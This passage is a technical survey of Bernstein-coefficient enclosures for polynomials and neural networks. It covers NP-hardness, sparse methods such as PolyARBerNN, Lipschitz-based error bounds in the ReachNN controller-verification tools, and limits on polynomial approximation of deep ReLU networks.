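The enclosure uses only the smallest and largest coefficients. Unless P = NP, no program can always find these two quickly without computing the others. The proof uses a problem about graphs.

As in the hardness proof for ReLU networks, give each vertex i of a graph an input xᵢ, so that every corner of the unit box divides the vertices into two groups. Such a division is called a cut, and its size is the number of edges that run between the groups. For each edge between i and j, add the term

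xᵢ + xⱼ − 2xᵢxⱼ.

At a corner, this term is 1 if the edge's two ends are in different groups and 0 otherwise, so the polynomial equals the size of the cut. The polynomial has degree 1 in each input, so its enclosure is exact, and its largest Bernstein coefficient equals both its maximum over the box and the size of the largest cut. Computing the size of the largest cut is a standard NP-hard problem.

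For a triangle, the polynomial is

2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃).

The polynomial for a triangle has eight Bernstein coefficients. The coefficients for the corners (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) are 0, and the other six are 2, because splitting the triangle's vertices into two nonempty groups always cuts exactly two edges. The polynomial for a graph with a thousand vertices may fit on a few pages, but it has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ Bernstein coefficients.

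Michelucci and colleagues proved the same hardness result using 3-SAT, a logic problem in which each clause requires at least one of three true-or-false conditions to hold. They turn each clause into a product of three factors that is 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds. The sum of these products counts the failed clauses, and its smallest Bernstein coefficient is zero exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause. Their paper also cites A. A. Gaganov's 1985 theorem that computing the exact range of a polynomial over a box is NP-hard. A reviewer pointed out that finding the smallest coefficient also solves the harder problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible, so known limits on approximating that problem may apply to Bernstein coefficients too.

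One way around this is to use a different set of bounds. For polynomials of degree 2, Michelucci and colleagues treat each product xᵢxⱼ as a separate unknown and constrain it using the fact that Bernstein basis polynomials are non-negative, for example (1 − xᵢ)(1 − xⱼ) ≥ 0. Bounding the polynomial then becomes a linear program, which takes only polynomial time to solve. With 784 inputs, the program has 308,504 unknowns, which is large but feasible. The bounds are usually looser than those from the full set of coefficients. On the triangle, setting each xᵢ to 1/2 and each product to 0 satisfies all the constraints and gives an upper bound of 3 instead of 2.

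Another option is to replace the box with a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to n dimensions. For a fixed degree, the number of Bernstein coefficients on a simplex grows only polynomially with n. But these coefficients bound the polynomial only over that simplex, and the standard subdivision splits an n-dimensional box into n! simplices.

### What sparse polynomials save

Many polynomials in practice have far fewer terms than Bernstein coefficients. In 2009 Andrew Smith introduced the implicit Bernstein form to exploit this. It splits each term into factors, one for each input. On the unit box, x₁² has the Bernstein coefficients 0, 0 and 1, and x₂ has 0 and 1. Each coefficient of 3x₁²x₂ is therefore 3 times one number from the first list and one from the second. The program stores only these short lists and computes a coefficient from them when it is needed. For a polynomial with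 t terms in n inputs, computing one coefficient takes (n + 1)t − 1 operations (Titi and Garloff, 2017, *Fast determination of the tensorial and simplicial Bernstein forms of multivariate polynomials*).

The program still has to find out which coefficient is smallest. Smith's method needs a box that lies in a single orthant, meaning that no input changes sign on it. Each term then either rises or falls steadily in each input, and so do its Bernstein coefficients. Three tests use this to fix the position of the smallest coefficient one input at a time:

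- Uniqueness applies if an input appears in only one term. If that term rises with the input, the smallest coefficient is at the low end of that input's range, and if it falls, at the high end.
- Monotonicity applies if the input appears in several terms that all rise or all fall.
- Dominance applies if some terms rise and others fall, but the smallest step in one group is larger than the whole variation of the other. In 10x₁ − x₁x₂ on the unit box, the first term rises by 10 and the second can fall by at most 1, so the low end of x₁ is again the right place to look.

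If the tests fail for k of the inputs, the program must compare up to (d + 1)ᵏ coefficients. When k is small, the total work is nearly proportional to the number of terms.

A polynomial's structure can greatly reduce the number of coefficients that need to be computed. One test polynomial in the 2018 paper by Titi and Garloff has seven inputs of degree 8, and each of its terms contains just one input. Computing all 4,782,969 coefficients on the unit box took their method 34 seconds on a laptop, and took an older method by Ray and Nataraj about 10 seconds. But this polynomial is a sum of seven polynomials in one input each, so its smallest coefficient is the sum of their smallest coefficients, and finding it requires only nine coefficients from each, or 63 in total.

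Sparsity alone does not guarantee such a saving. The triangle's polynomial has only six terms, yet all three tests fail on it. The term 2x₁ rises with a step of 2, while the two falling terms that contain x₁ can together vary by 4. Titi and Garloff observe that Smith tested the method on sparse, low-degree polynomials with few or no terms that combined several inputs. In *A Matrix Method for Efficient Computation of Bernstein Coefficients* (2012), Ray and Nataraj call Smith's method efficient when a polynomial has far fewer terms than Bernstein coefficients. Polynomials that approximate another function often lack these properties. Titi and Garloff note that a Taylor polynomial is generally not sparse, so the implicit form has no advantage there. Composing polynomials layer by layer, as a network would, also multiplies their degrees.

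### A cost that does not depend on the number of inputs?

Fatnassi and Shoukry state that their solver, PolyARBerNN, can find the smallest and largest coefficients in O(2(l + 1)²) operations, where l is the highest degree in any input. The number of inputs does not appear in this formula. They cite Smith's paper for the method and restrict the claim to boxes in a single orthant.

That restriction is not enough. The unit box lies in a single orthant, and the polynomial for the largest cut has l = 1, so the formula would allow eight operations, up to a constant factor, for a graph of any size. The claim can hold only for polynomials on which the three tests succeed for nearly every input. If they leave two inputs undecided, for example, there are (l + 1)² candidates for the smallest coefficient and as many for the largest, which matches the stated figure. Even then, a program must read the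 polynomial, which takes longer with more inputs.

An alternative that takes little computation is to bound each term separately and add up the bounds, which works for every polynomial on such a box. The result is sound, but it loses the tightness gained from the Bernstein form. A single term reaches its extremes at corners of the box, so adding these extremes is the same as term-by-term interval arithmetic. For the triangle, this method gives [−6, 6] instead of [0, 2].

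Subdivision also becomes less effective when the terms are bounded separately. On an interval that extends h either side of 1/2, the range of x² − x has width h² and the Bernstein enclosure has width 2h². Bounding the two terms separately gives a width of 4h. With h = 0.01, the three widths are 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.04. Halving h would quarter the first two but only halve the third.

Boxes that cross zero raise a further cost. PolyARBerNN first cuts its input region into orthants, which can mean up to 2ⁿ pieces.

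The solver was nevertheless fast in tests. Fatnassi and Shoukry compared it with the PVS library on seven problems that the library's authors had used.

| Problem | PVS (seconds) | PolyARBerNN (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caprasse | 0.03 | 0.025 | 1.2 |
| Lotka–Volterra | 0.22 | 0.026 | 8.5 |
| Reaction diffusion | 0.25 | 0.018 | 14 |
| Butcher | 0.46 | 0.029 | 16 |
| Schwefel | 1.23 | 0.022 | 56 |
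| Magnetism | 1.82 | 0.028 | 65 |
| Heart dipole | 15.01 | 0.031 | 484 |

The median ratio is 16, so the hundredfold speedup in the paper's abstract depends heavily on the heart dipole problem. PVS also spends part of its time producing a proof that it can check step by step.

The comparison with the general-purpose solvers Z3 and Yices used larger problems and a one-hour time limit. In one series the polynomials had two variables and degrees up to 1,000, and in another they had degree 30 and up to 200 variables. PolyARBerNN solved every instance within seconds, taking about 20 seconds on one with ten constraints in 200 variables. Z3 and Yices timed out on the harder instances. The reported speedup on the 200-variable problem is 200-fold, close to the ratio of the one-hour limit to 20 seconds, which is 180.

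The number of inputs may still matter despite these results. A polynomial of degree 30 in each of 200 variables has about 10²⁹⁸ Bernstein coefficients and could have as many terms, so the test polynomials must have been extremely sparse. The region also cannot have crossed zero in more than a few dozen variables, or the initial cut into orthants would not have finished.

Fatnassi and Shoukry also built an optimiser, PolyAROpt, on top of the solver. It stops cutting once every undecided region is smaller than a chosen volume ε, and they prove that its answer is within 2L√n · ε^(1/n) of the true optimum, where L is the polynomial's Lipschitz constant. They ran it with up to 70 variables. For n = 70 and ε = 0.001, the formula gives an error of about 15L, which is more than the polynomial can vary over the unit box (at most 8.4L). The error bound is this large because a 70-dimensional cube with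 a volume of 0.001 has sides of length 0.9, and reducing them to 0.01 would require an ε of 10⁻¹⁴⁰.

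## What happens when the model is not a polynomial?

A natural way to apply the enclosure theorem to a network that is not a polynomial is to find a polynomial close to the network and compute the polynomial's Bernstein coefficients. The smallest and largest coefficients bound the polynomial. Bounding the network also requires proving how far it can differ from the polynomial, and that proof takes most of the work.

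### Two lists of numbers named after Bernstein

Bernstein's 1912 construction takes the values of a function f on a regular grid with d steps per side and uses them as the Bernstein coefficients of a polynomial, called the Bernstein approximation of degree d. These grid values are easy to confuse with the coefficients obtained by converting a polynomial from power form. The smallest and largest grid values bound the approximation but not f itself, which can take any value between the grid points.

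Three ReLU neurons are enough to produce a false certificate. Take the network

N(x) = 6·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 12·ReLU(x − 1/2) + 6·ReLU(x − 2/3)

on [0, 1]. Its output is zero up to x = 1/3, climbs to 1 at x = 1/2, falls back to zero at x = 2/3 and stays there. The Bernstein approximation of degree 3 uses the values at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which are all zero. All four coefficients are therefore zero, and so is the polynomial. A program that reported the smallest and largest coefficients as bounds on the network would certify an output range of [0, 0], although the true range is [0, 1].

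A checker who recomputed the coefficients would find no mistake, because they are correct for the zero polynomial. The error is that the certificate bounds this polynomial instead of the original function. A higher degree does not remove the problem, since a narrow enough spike fits between the points of any grid. At degree 6 the grid includes x = 1/2, and the coefficients 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 give exactly the right range, but a checker could not tell from the coefficients alone that the range is right.

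### Widening the range by the error

When the network is not a polynomial, we can approximate it with one and prove that the two differ by at most some number ε everywhere on the box. If the polynomial's Bernstein coefficients range from m to M, the network's output on the box lies in [m − ε, M + ε].

A Lipschitz constant L for the network is enough to compute such an ε. Suppose the network f has n inputs and the approximation has degree dⱼ in input j. On the unit box,

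ε = (L/2) · √(1/d₁ + 1/d₂ + … + 1/dₙ).

*Approximation of functions with one-bit neural networks* (Güntürk and Li, 2021) proves this for equal degrees. The argument interprets the Bernstein basis as coin-tossing probabilities and also works for unequal degrees. Fix a point x in the box.

1. For each input j, toss a coin dⱼ times, where the chance of heads is xⱼ. The fractions of heads, one for each input, are the coordinates of a random grid point G.
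2. The Bernstein approximation weights each grid value by the probability that G lands on that grid point. Its value at x is therefore the average of f(G).
3. The difference between this average and f(x) is at most the average of |f(G) − f(x)|, which is at most L times the average distance from G to x.
4. An average distance is never larger than the square root of the average squared distance. The fraction of heads for input j has mean xⱼ and variance xⱼ(1 − xⱼ)/dⱼ, which is at most 1/(4dⱼ). Adding up the variances gives an average squared distance of at most (1/d₁ + … + 1/dₙ)/4, and the formula follows.

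If the box has sides of length wⱼ instead of 1, each 1/dⱼ becomes wⱼ²/dⱼ.

The three-neuron network has L = 6, so at degree 3 the bound is ε = 3/√3, or about 1.73. The repaired enclosure is about [−1.73, 1.73]. It contains the true range of [0, 1] but is almost three and a half times as wide.

### How high the degree must be

The error bound shrinks slowly as the degree grows. Suppose L times the width of the box is 1, so the output can change by at most 1 along any side. If we want ε = 0.05 and use the same degree d in all n inputs, setting √(n/d)/2 = 0.05 gives d = 100n. The polynomial then has (100n + 1)ⁿ coefficients, and computing each one takes one run of the network.

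The slow rate actually occurs for ReLU networks and is not just a weakness of the proof. The function |x − 1/2| has L = 1 and a crease like those in a ReLU network. Its Bernstein approximation of degree 100 is off by about 0.0398 at the crease, compared with the formula's bound of 0.05. Halving the error there takes about four times the degree.

For smooth functions, Güntürk and Li also prove a smaller error bound of nM/(8d), where M bounds the function, its partial derivatives, and the Lipschitz constants of those derivatives. If M = 1 on the unit box, degree 5 is enough for an error of 0.05 with two inputs, and degree 10 is enough with four. The bound applies to networks built from sigmoid or tanh, two smooth S-shaped activation functions, but using it requires a proven value for M. Heitzinger (2003) notes in *Univariate Bernstein Polynomials* that the error of Bernstein approximation cannot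 shrink faster than this 1/d rate unless the function is linear. Other polynomials of the same degree can come closer to the function, though there is a limit on how close.

If we only want the output range, a simpler, direct argument uses the same grid values and the same L. Every point of the unit box is within √n/(2d) of some grid point, so the network's output there is within L√n/(2d) of a grid value. Widening the range of the grid values by L√n/(2d) at each end therefore bounds the output without the polynomial. The Bernstein argument widens the same range by √d times as much. For the three-neuron network at degree 3, the direct argument gives [−1, 1], whose upper bound is exact. The table shows what each argument needs for an error of 0.05.

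| Inputs | Degree for the Bernstein bound | Network runs | Grid steps per side for the direct bound | Network runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 101 | 10 | 11 |
| 2 | 200 | 40,401 | 15 | 256 |
| 3 | 300 | 27,270,901 | 18 | 6,859 |
| 4 | 400 | about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 20 | 194,481 |

The verification method of Entesari and colleagues works in this direct way, and it also splits only the boxes that could still affect the result. So if only a Lipschitz constant is known, the Bernstein approximation is a poor way to find an output range. It can still be worth computing if a formula for the network is needed for another purpose.

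### Controllers in a loop

That need arises when a network controls a machine. At regular intervals, the network reads the machine's state, such as its position and velocity, and outputs a control signal. The machine then moves according to a differential equation until the next reading. An engineer may want to prove that the machine reaches a goal region from every starting state in some box.

An interval for the control signal is often not enough for this, because the proof must then allow every signal in the interval to occur with every state in the box. But the controller produces only one signal for each state. This is the dependency problem again, and the extra width accumulates from one step to the next. A polynomial in the state variables plus an error interval keeps most of the connection between state and signal. This pair is called a Taylor model, even if the polynomial does not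 come from a Taylor expansion.

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019) built *ReachNN*, the first of these tools to use Bernstein approximations for the whole controller. They chose Bernstein approximations over Taylor expansions because a ReLU network has no derivative at some points, and a Bernstein approximation needs only the network's values. Their method therefore accepts any network with a known Lipschitz constant, including networks that mix several kinds of activation. To find that constant, the tool bounds how much each layer can stretch distances and multiplies these bounds.

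ReachNN uses the Bernstein polynomial as an approximation and does not rely on the enclosure theorem. It passes the polynomial to a Taylor model program, which combines it with the differential equation. The published method does not use the smallest and largest Bernstein coefficients. Its guarantee depends on the error interval, for which Huang and colleagues give two estimates.

The first is the Lipschitz formula above, multiplied by the longest side of the box. It needs no further runs of the network, but it is far too loose at low degrees. For two inputs with degree 1 in each, and L times the longest side equal to 1, it gives an error bound of 0.71.

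The second estimate uses sampling:

1. Cut side j of the box into pⱼ equal parts, which divides the box into small cells.
2. At the centre c of each cell, compute the difference between the polynomial P and the network f.
3. Take the largest of these differences and add L times the diagonal of a cell.

Between the centre of a cell and any other point in it, the network's output changes by at most L times half the cell's diagonal. Huang and colleagues assume the same limit for the polynomial, and adding the two limits gives the full diagonal in the last step. As the cells shrink, the estimate approaches the true error.

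The user chooses a precision δ for the Lipschitz term, and the tool cuts side j into about L·wⱼ·√n/δ parts. If L·wⱼ is 1 for every side and δ is 0.01, two inputs require 20,164 samples and four require 1.6 billion. This estimate makes low degrees usable, but the number of samples also grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

In one experiment, Huang and colleagues compared Bernstein approximations with a plain interval on a machine with two state variables, whose controller has two hidden layers of 20 neurons with both ReLU and tanh activations. When they gave the program only an interval for the control signal, the computed region of possible states grew uncontrollably within 25 steps. With Bernstein approximations of degree 3 in each variable, ReachNN proved in 589 seconds that the machine reaches the goal region after 35 steps.

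### What ReachNN could and could not prove

The full test covered four controllers for each of six systems with two to four state variables. ReachNN proved that the system reaches its goal in 16 of the 24 cases. The two existing tools used for comparison were Sherlock, which handles only ReLU controllers, and Verisig, which handles only sigmoid and tanh.

Sherlock and ReachNN both succeeded on all six ReLU controllers, but Sherlock was much faster.

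| System | State variables | ReachNN (seconds) | Sherlock (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3,184 | 41 | 78 |
| 2 | 2 | 128 | 3 | 43 |
| 3 | 2 | 982 | 139 | 7 |
| 4 | 3 | 396 | 19 | 21 |
| 5 | 3 | 5,487 | 12 | 457 |
| 6 | 4 | 7,842 | 33 | 238 |

Huang and colleagues blame the number of samples. They point out that their error estimate is conservative because it uses no information about the network except its Lipschitz constant.

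ReachNN and Verisig each succeeded on some controllers where the other failed. ReachNN proved that the sigmoid controllers of the first two systems reach the goal, while Verisig returned "Unknown" for them. On the four-variable system, ReachNN returned "No" for the sigmoid controller after about nine hours and for the tanh controller after about one hour. Verisig proved in about 35 seconds each that these two controllers reach the goal, so a "No" from ReachNN is not a disproof. Huang and colleagues attribute ReachNN's failures mainly to large approximation errors. Neither of the other tools could handle the six controllers that mixed activation types, and ReachNN succeeded on four of those.

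ReachNN used polynomials of degree 1 in each variable for all six ReLU controllers, although the Lipschitz formula gives degrees in the hundreds. The low degree was probably enough because the boxes were small. A ReLU network is linear on any box where no neuron switches between its two pieces, and a Bernstein approximation of degree 1 in each input reproduces a linear function exactly.

Measurements by Huang and colleagues fit this. On a 0.2 by 0.2 box in the second system, the sampled error was around 10⁻¹² for the ReLU controller, small enough to be rounding error, and around 10⁻⁴ for the sigmoid and tanh controllers. Yet ReachNN's error bound for the ReLU controller was 0.009, so almost all of it must have come from the Lipschitz term. On such a box, interval bound propagation may provide a proof with much less computation. If the interval for every pre-activation stays on one side of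 zero, the network is linear on the box and the proof needs no samples.

The error bounds for the ReLU controllers were, however, well above the chosen precision on two systems: 0.021 against 0.01 on the third, and 0.0097 against 0.001 on the sixth. The polynomial and the network must have differed noticeably at some sampled points, presumably because creases crossed some of the boxes.

### A Lipschitz constant that holds only for one input

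The sampling estimate assumes that the degree-d Bernstein approximation has the same Lipschitz constant, L, as the network. Huang and colleagues cite Brown, Elliott and Paget (1987), *Lipschitz constants for the Bernstein polynomials of a Lipschitz continuous function*, for this step. The paper's theorem concerns functions of one input, for which the proof is short. The Bernstein coefficients of the derivative are d times the differences between neighbouring grid values. Neighbouring grid points are 1/d apart, so each difference is at most L/d in absolute value, and the derivative is at most L in absolute value.

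With two inputs the claim is false. The function √(x² + y²) is the distance from the origin, so it has Lipschitz constant 1. Its values at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are 0, 1, 1 and √2. The Bernstein approximation of degree 1 in each input is therefore

x + y − (2 − √2)xy.

The polynomial's gradient at the origin is (1, 1), which has length √2, so near the origin the polynomial changes about 1.41 times as fast along the diagonal as the original function ever does.

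The same thing happens with a ReLU network. Bollig's network for the maximum of two inputs also has Lipschitz constant 1, and its approximation x + y − xy has the same gradient of (1, 1) at the origin.

The one-input argument still works along each coordinate separately, so no partial derivative of the approximation exceeds L. With n inputs, the gradient has length at most √n · L. This bound agrees with a result in *A generalization of Kantorovich operators for convex compact subsets* (2016) that Bernstein approximation on the unit box preserves the Lipschitz constant when distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the coordinates. Converting to straight-line distance can increase the constant by a factor of up to √n. No smaller factor works in general, because the approximation to the maximum of n inputs attains it at the origin.

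In the sampling estimate, the Lipschitz term must therefore grow from L times the diagonal of a cell to

(1 + √n)/2 · L times the diagonal.

The increase is about 21% for two inputs, 37% for three and 50% for four. To keep the same precision, a tool has to increase the number of parts on each side by the same percentage, which takes about 1.5 times as many samples for two inputs and five times as many for four. It could also compute a constant for the particular polynomial from the differences between neighbouring coefficients. This constant is often smaller than √n · L.

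The gap in the proof does not mean that any of ReachNN's results are wrong. For the maximum network on the unit box, treated as a single cell, the published estimate is about 1.66, well above the true error of 0.25. The published formula may hold for some other reason, but a sound tool should use the larger constant until someone proves that it does.

### Faster sampling and retrained controllers

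A large Lipschitz constant hurts ReachNN more than anything else except the number of inputs. Huang and colleagues tried to verify a controller that balances a pendulum on a moving cart, a system with four state variables. Their upper bound on the controller's Lipschitz constant was 874.5. By step 10 of 25, the error was too large for the analysis to be useful.

They then trained a second network, the student, to imitate the first, the teacher, with a penalty on the student's Lipschitz constant. The student's constant was at most 14.7, about 60 times smaller than the teacher's. For four inputs and a fixed precision, this reduces the number of samples by a factor of more than 12 million. The computed regions became much tighter, and in simulation the student controlled the pendulum about as well as the teacher.

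The resulting guarantee covers only the student. This may be acceptable for a controller, since the engineer can replace the teacher with the student, but it would not be if the teacher stayed in use.

In *ReachNN**, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2020) turned the prototype into a tool with optional retraining. They also moved the sampling to a graphics processor, which can evaluate many samples at once. This made the analysis 7 to 422 times faster. The largest gain was on the sigmoid controller of the four-variable system, where the time fell from 32,499 seconds to 77, though the answer was still "No".

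Retraining changed the result from "Unknown" to "Yes" for the tanh controllers of the first two systems. In another test, the machine also had to avoid an obstacle on its way to the goal. The tool ran for 12,718 seconds on the original controller and returned "Unknown", but it verified a retrained one in 103 seconds. Retraining took about four minutes on average. In the obstacle test, Fan and colleagues set the tolerance for the training error between the two controllers at 0.4, so the retrained controller was not necessarily a close copy of the original.

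Faster hardware helps less as the number of inputs grows. With four inputs, a computer 422 times faster can cut each side into only about 4.5 times as many parts in the same time, which makes the Lipschitz term about 4.5 times smaller. With ten inputs, the factor would be less than two.

All five researchers who developed ReachNN later worked on *POLAR-Express*, a tool that does not approximate the controller from end to end. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) write that end-to-end approximation cannot handle more than a few dimensions because it requires samples from the whole input space. *POLAR-Express* instead carries polynomials with error intervals through the network one layer at a time, and they tested it on systems with up to 12 state variables.

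*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) bounds networks whose activation functions are themselves Bernstein polynomials, so its bounds on them need no allowance for approximation error. One of its examples is a student network trained to imitate part of TinyBERT, a small language model. *BernBRS* proves bounds for the student but tests only empirically how closely the student matches TinyBERT. Without a proved limit on the difference between the two over the whole box, the bounds do not apply to TinyBERT, just as the four zero coefficients did not apply to the three-neuron network.

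## Would a better polynomial solve the problem?

Other polynomials of the same degree can approximate the function much more closely than the Bernstein approximation does. For a single neuron, the best polynomial needs a far lower degree to reach the same accuracy, but that polynomial's Bernstein coefficients can lie far outside its range. For some deep networks, even with one input, every polynomial of moderate degree is a poor approximation.

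### One neuron

The Bernstein approximation of ReLU on [−1, 1] with even degree d has its largest error at the kink, x = 0. The error there is half the probability of getting exactly d/2 heads in d fair coin tosses, or about 0.40/√d. This follows from a coin-tossing argument that *Bernstein approximation and beyond* (Cui and Pillichshammer, 2023) extends to other approximation schemes.

Since ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2, any polynomial approximation of |x| gives one of ReLU with half the error. On the interval, |x| − x² ranges from 0 to 1/4, so x² + 1/8 is within 1/8 of |x|, and no other polynomial of degree 2 does better. Therefore (x² + x + 1/8)/2 is within 1/16 of ReLU, while the Bernstein approximation of degree 2 is off by 1/4 at the kink.

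Bernstein showed that d times the smallest possible error of a degree-d polynomial approximation to |x| approaches a fixed number as d grows, and he placed that number between 0.278 and 0.286. It is now called Bernstein's constant and is about 0.2802, so the smallest possible error for ReLU is about 0.14/d. An error of 0.01 takes a degree of about 14, compared with about 1,600 for the Bernstein approximation. An error of 0.001 takes a degree of about 140, compared with about 160,000.

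### What sets the rate

The smoother a function is, the faster the best polynomials approach it. Dunham Jackson proved that if a function has r continuous derivatives, the error of the best polynomial of degree d shrinks faster than 1/dʳ. *Iterated Bernstein polynomial approximations* (2009) compares this result with the Bernstein approximation, whose error shrinks no faster than 1/d for any curved function, however smooth. On [0, 1], the Bernstein approximation needs degree 25 to come within 0.01 of x², which is itself a polynomial of degree 2.

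Sigmoid and tanh do better still. *Walshness* (2026) uses the classical result that a polynomial of degree proportional to log(2/δ) comes within δ of such a function. How fast the error falls depends on where the function breaks down when its input is a complex number. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) has a zero denominator at z = ±iπ. If the pre-activation lies in [−R, R], each additional degree eventually divides the best error by about

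π/R + √(1 + (π/R)²).

Each additional degree divides the error by about 6.4 when R = 1, but only by about 1.36 when R = 10. Reducing the error by a factor of 100 therefore requires raising the degree by two or three when R = 1 and by about 15 when R = 10. Large weights and wide boxes both increase R. ReLU is not differentiable at zero, which lies inside the interval, so its approximation error never falls exponentially with degree.

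### Coefficients far outside the range

We could convert the better polynomial to Bernstein form and apply the enclosure theorem to it, but its Bernstein coefficients could fall outside the function's range. The coefficients of a Bernstein approximation stay within that range because they are values of the function.

Even at degree 2, a polynomial that approximates ReLU more closely can give a wider enclosure. On [−1, 1], the polynomial (x² + x + 1/8)/2 has an error of 1/16 and the Bernstein coefficients 1/16, −7/16 and 17/16. Widening the range of the coefficients by the error on each side gives the enclosure [−1/2, 9/8]. The Bernstein approximation has the coefficients 0, 0 and 1. Its error is 1/4, four times as large, but its enclosure [−1/4, 5/4] is narrower.

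The gap grows quickly with the degree. Chebyshev polynomials are the usual building blocks of good approximations. The one of degree d, written T_d, satisfies T_d(cos θ) = cos dθ, so it stays between −1 and 1 on [−1, 1]. To move it to [0, 1], we use T_d(2x − 1). Setting x = cos²θ turns this into cos 2dθ, which is the real part of (cos θ + i sin θ)²ᵈ. Expanding that power gives a sum of terms

(−1)ᵈ⁻ᵏ · C(2d, 2k) · xᵏ(1 − x)ᵈ⁻ᵏ,

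and dividing by C(d, k) gives the Bernstein coefficients:

cₖ = (−1)ᵈ⁻ᵏ · C(2d, 2k)/C(d, k).

*Characterization of the generalized Chebyshev-type polynomials of first kind* (2015) derives the Bernstein form of a wider family.

For degree 10, the Bernstein coefficients are 1, −19, 107.7, −323, 599.9 and −733.2, followed by the first five in reverse order. The middle coefficient has absolute value C(20, 10)/C(10, 5) = 184,756/252. The polynomial stays within [−1, 1], but the coefficients only bound it to [−733.2, 599.9]. The largest absolute value among the coefficients roughly doubles with each additional degree.

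Subdivision makes the enclosure useful again. The table shows the result of repeatedly halving every piece.

| Pieces | Enclosure |
|---|---|
| 1 | [−733.2, 599.9] |
| 2 | [−9, 17.7] |
| 4 | [−4, 2.5] |
| 8 | [−1.71, 1.20] |

The second row matches Garloff's degree-10 example, which is this Chebyshev polynomial on half of its natural interval.

Good approximations to ReLU behave the same way. The Chebyshev expansion of ReLU on [−1, 1], truncated at degree 14, is within 0.022 of ReLU, about a fifth of the Bernstein approximation's error at that degree, but its middle Bernstein coefficient is about −41.

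With one input, cutting the interval into pieces requires far fewer coefficients than raising the degree. Eight pieces of degree 14 have 120 coefficients in total, while a Bernstein approximation of degree 1,600 has 1,601. If a model with four inputs needed the same degrees and cuts in each input, the totals would be about 207 million and 6.6 trillion. Even with the better polynomial, the number of coefficients grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Someone must also prove how far that polynomial lies from the network.

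Small coefficients don't guarantee a tight enclosure either. *Approximation with one-bit polynomials in Bernstein form* (2021) studies approximations whose coefficients are all 1 or −1. If both values occur, the enclosure is [−1, 1], no matter how narrow the function's range is.

### Depth defeats every polynomial

The tent map rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes it with three ReLU neurons as

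ReLU(2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)).

For inputs in [0, 1], the outer ReLU changes nothing, so one layer of two neurons is enough. The output also lies in [0, 1], so it can be the input to another copy.

Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, chains k copies and counts how often the result oscillates. Applied to polynomials, the argument runs as follows:

1. The tent map covers [0, 1] once on the way up and once on the way down. Each additional copy therefore replaces the previous graph with two compressed copies of it, side by side.
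2. With k copies, the output is 0 at the even multiples of 1/2ᵏ and 1 at the odd multiples. It alternates between 0 and 1 at 2ᵏ + 1 points.
3. Suppose a polynomial p stays within less than 1/2 of the network on [0, 1]. Then p is below 1/2 wherever the network outputs 0 and above 1/2 wherever it outputs 1.
4. So p − 1/2 changes sign between each pair of neighbouring points, which gives it at least 2ᵏ roots. A nonzero polynomial has no more roots than its degree, so p has degree at least 2ᵏ.

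Twenty copies use 40 neurons, and any polynomial that follows them this closely has a degree of at least 1,048,576. The constant 1/2 is never off by more than 1/2, so no polynomial of lower degree has a smaller worst-case error than that constant.

A sparse polynomial of very high degree does not help. In *Neural networks and rational functions* (2017), Telgarsky uses Descartes' rule of signs, which limits a polynomial's number of positive roots by its number of terms, to prove a theorem about ratios of polynomials, including ordinary polynomials. If the numerator and denominator together have at most 2ᵏ⁻² terms, the ratio differs from the k-fold tent map by at least 1/64 on average. For 20 copies of the tent map, this bound applies to ratios with up to 262,144 terms.

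### Many inputs

The k-fold tent map is extremely steep, with a Lipschitz constant of 2ᵏ. With many inputs, some gently sloping functions are also hard to approximate. Ivanisvili, Vershynin and Xie (2024), in *Jackson's inequality on the hypercube*, state a lower bound that goes back to a 1960 paper by G. G. Lorentz. It applies to any family of functions formed by choosing coefficients for a fixed list of terms, such as the polynomials of a given degree. The following variant of the argument doubles their constant:

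1. Place m + 1 evenly spaced points along each side of the unit box. This gives a grid of (m + 1)ⁿ points for n inputs.
2. If the family has fewer coefficients than there are grid points, some set of weights, not all zero, makes the weighted sum of p over the grid zero for every p in the family.
3. Choose a function f that equals L/(2m) where the weight is positive and −L/(2m) elsewhere on the grid. Its values differ by at most L/m, and no two grid points are closer than 1/m, so f extends to the whole box with Lipschitz constant L.
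4. The weighted sum of f − p equals L/(2m) times the sum of the weights' absolute values. At some grid point, f and p therefore differ by at least L/(2m).

Take L = 1 and an error of 0.05. With m = 9 the guaranteed error is 1/18, or about 0.056, which is above that limit. A family that approximates every such function therefore needs at least 10ⁿ coefficients, which is 10,000 for four inputs and 10⁷⁸⁴ for an MNIST image. Polynomials with degree d in each input have (d + 1)ⁿ coefficients, so d must be at least 9, while the Bernstein approximation's error bound required d = 100n. According to *Polynomial Threshold Functions* (2009), a total degree of order n³ᐟ²L/ε is enough for an error of ε.

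Other kinds of formula face a similar limit. Vozmishchev (2026), in *Description Complexity Bounds for Analytic Approximations of Lipschitz Functions*, counts the bits needed to write down an approximation in any language. For L = 1 and an error of 0.05, suppose we divide the box into 4ⁿ cells and, in each cell, either place a bump of height 1/8 or leave the function flat. Any two of the resulting functions differ by 1/8 somewhere, so no formula is within 0.05 of both. Some of these functions therefore need at least 4ⁿ bits to approximate this closely.

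These bounds concern the hardest functions with a given Lipschitz constant L, and a particular network may be much easier. With 16 inputs, the hardest functions need more than 4.2 billion bits. A network of 124 million weights, each stored in 32 bits, takes about 4 billion bits, so it cannot be one of them. A method must allow for the hardest functions if it uses only L, but not if it uses the weights.

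### Are trained networks easier?

Measurements suggest that trained networks rarely come near the worst case for depth. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that in a randomly initialised ReLU network, the average number of linear pieces along a line grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. It also finds experimentally that networks still have far fewer pieces than the exponential maximum after training. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) reports the same even for tasks on which more pieces would help. Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to produce a function like twenty chained tent maps. However, even with a single crease inside the box, the best polynomial's error shrinks no faster than 1/d, so having fewer creases lowers the required degree without changing the rate.

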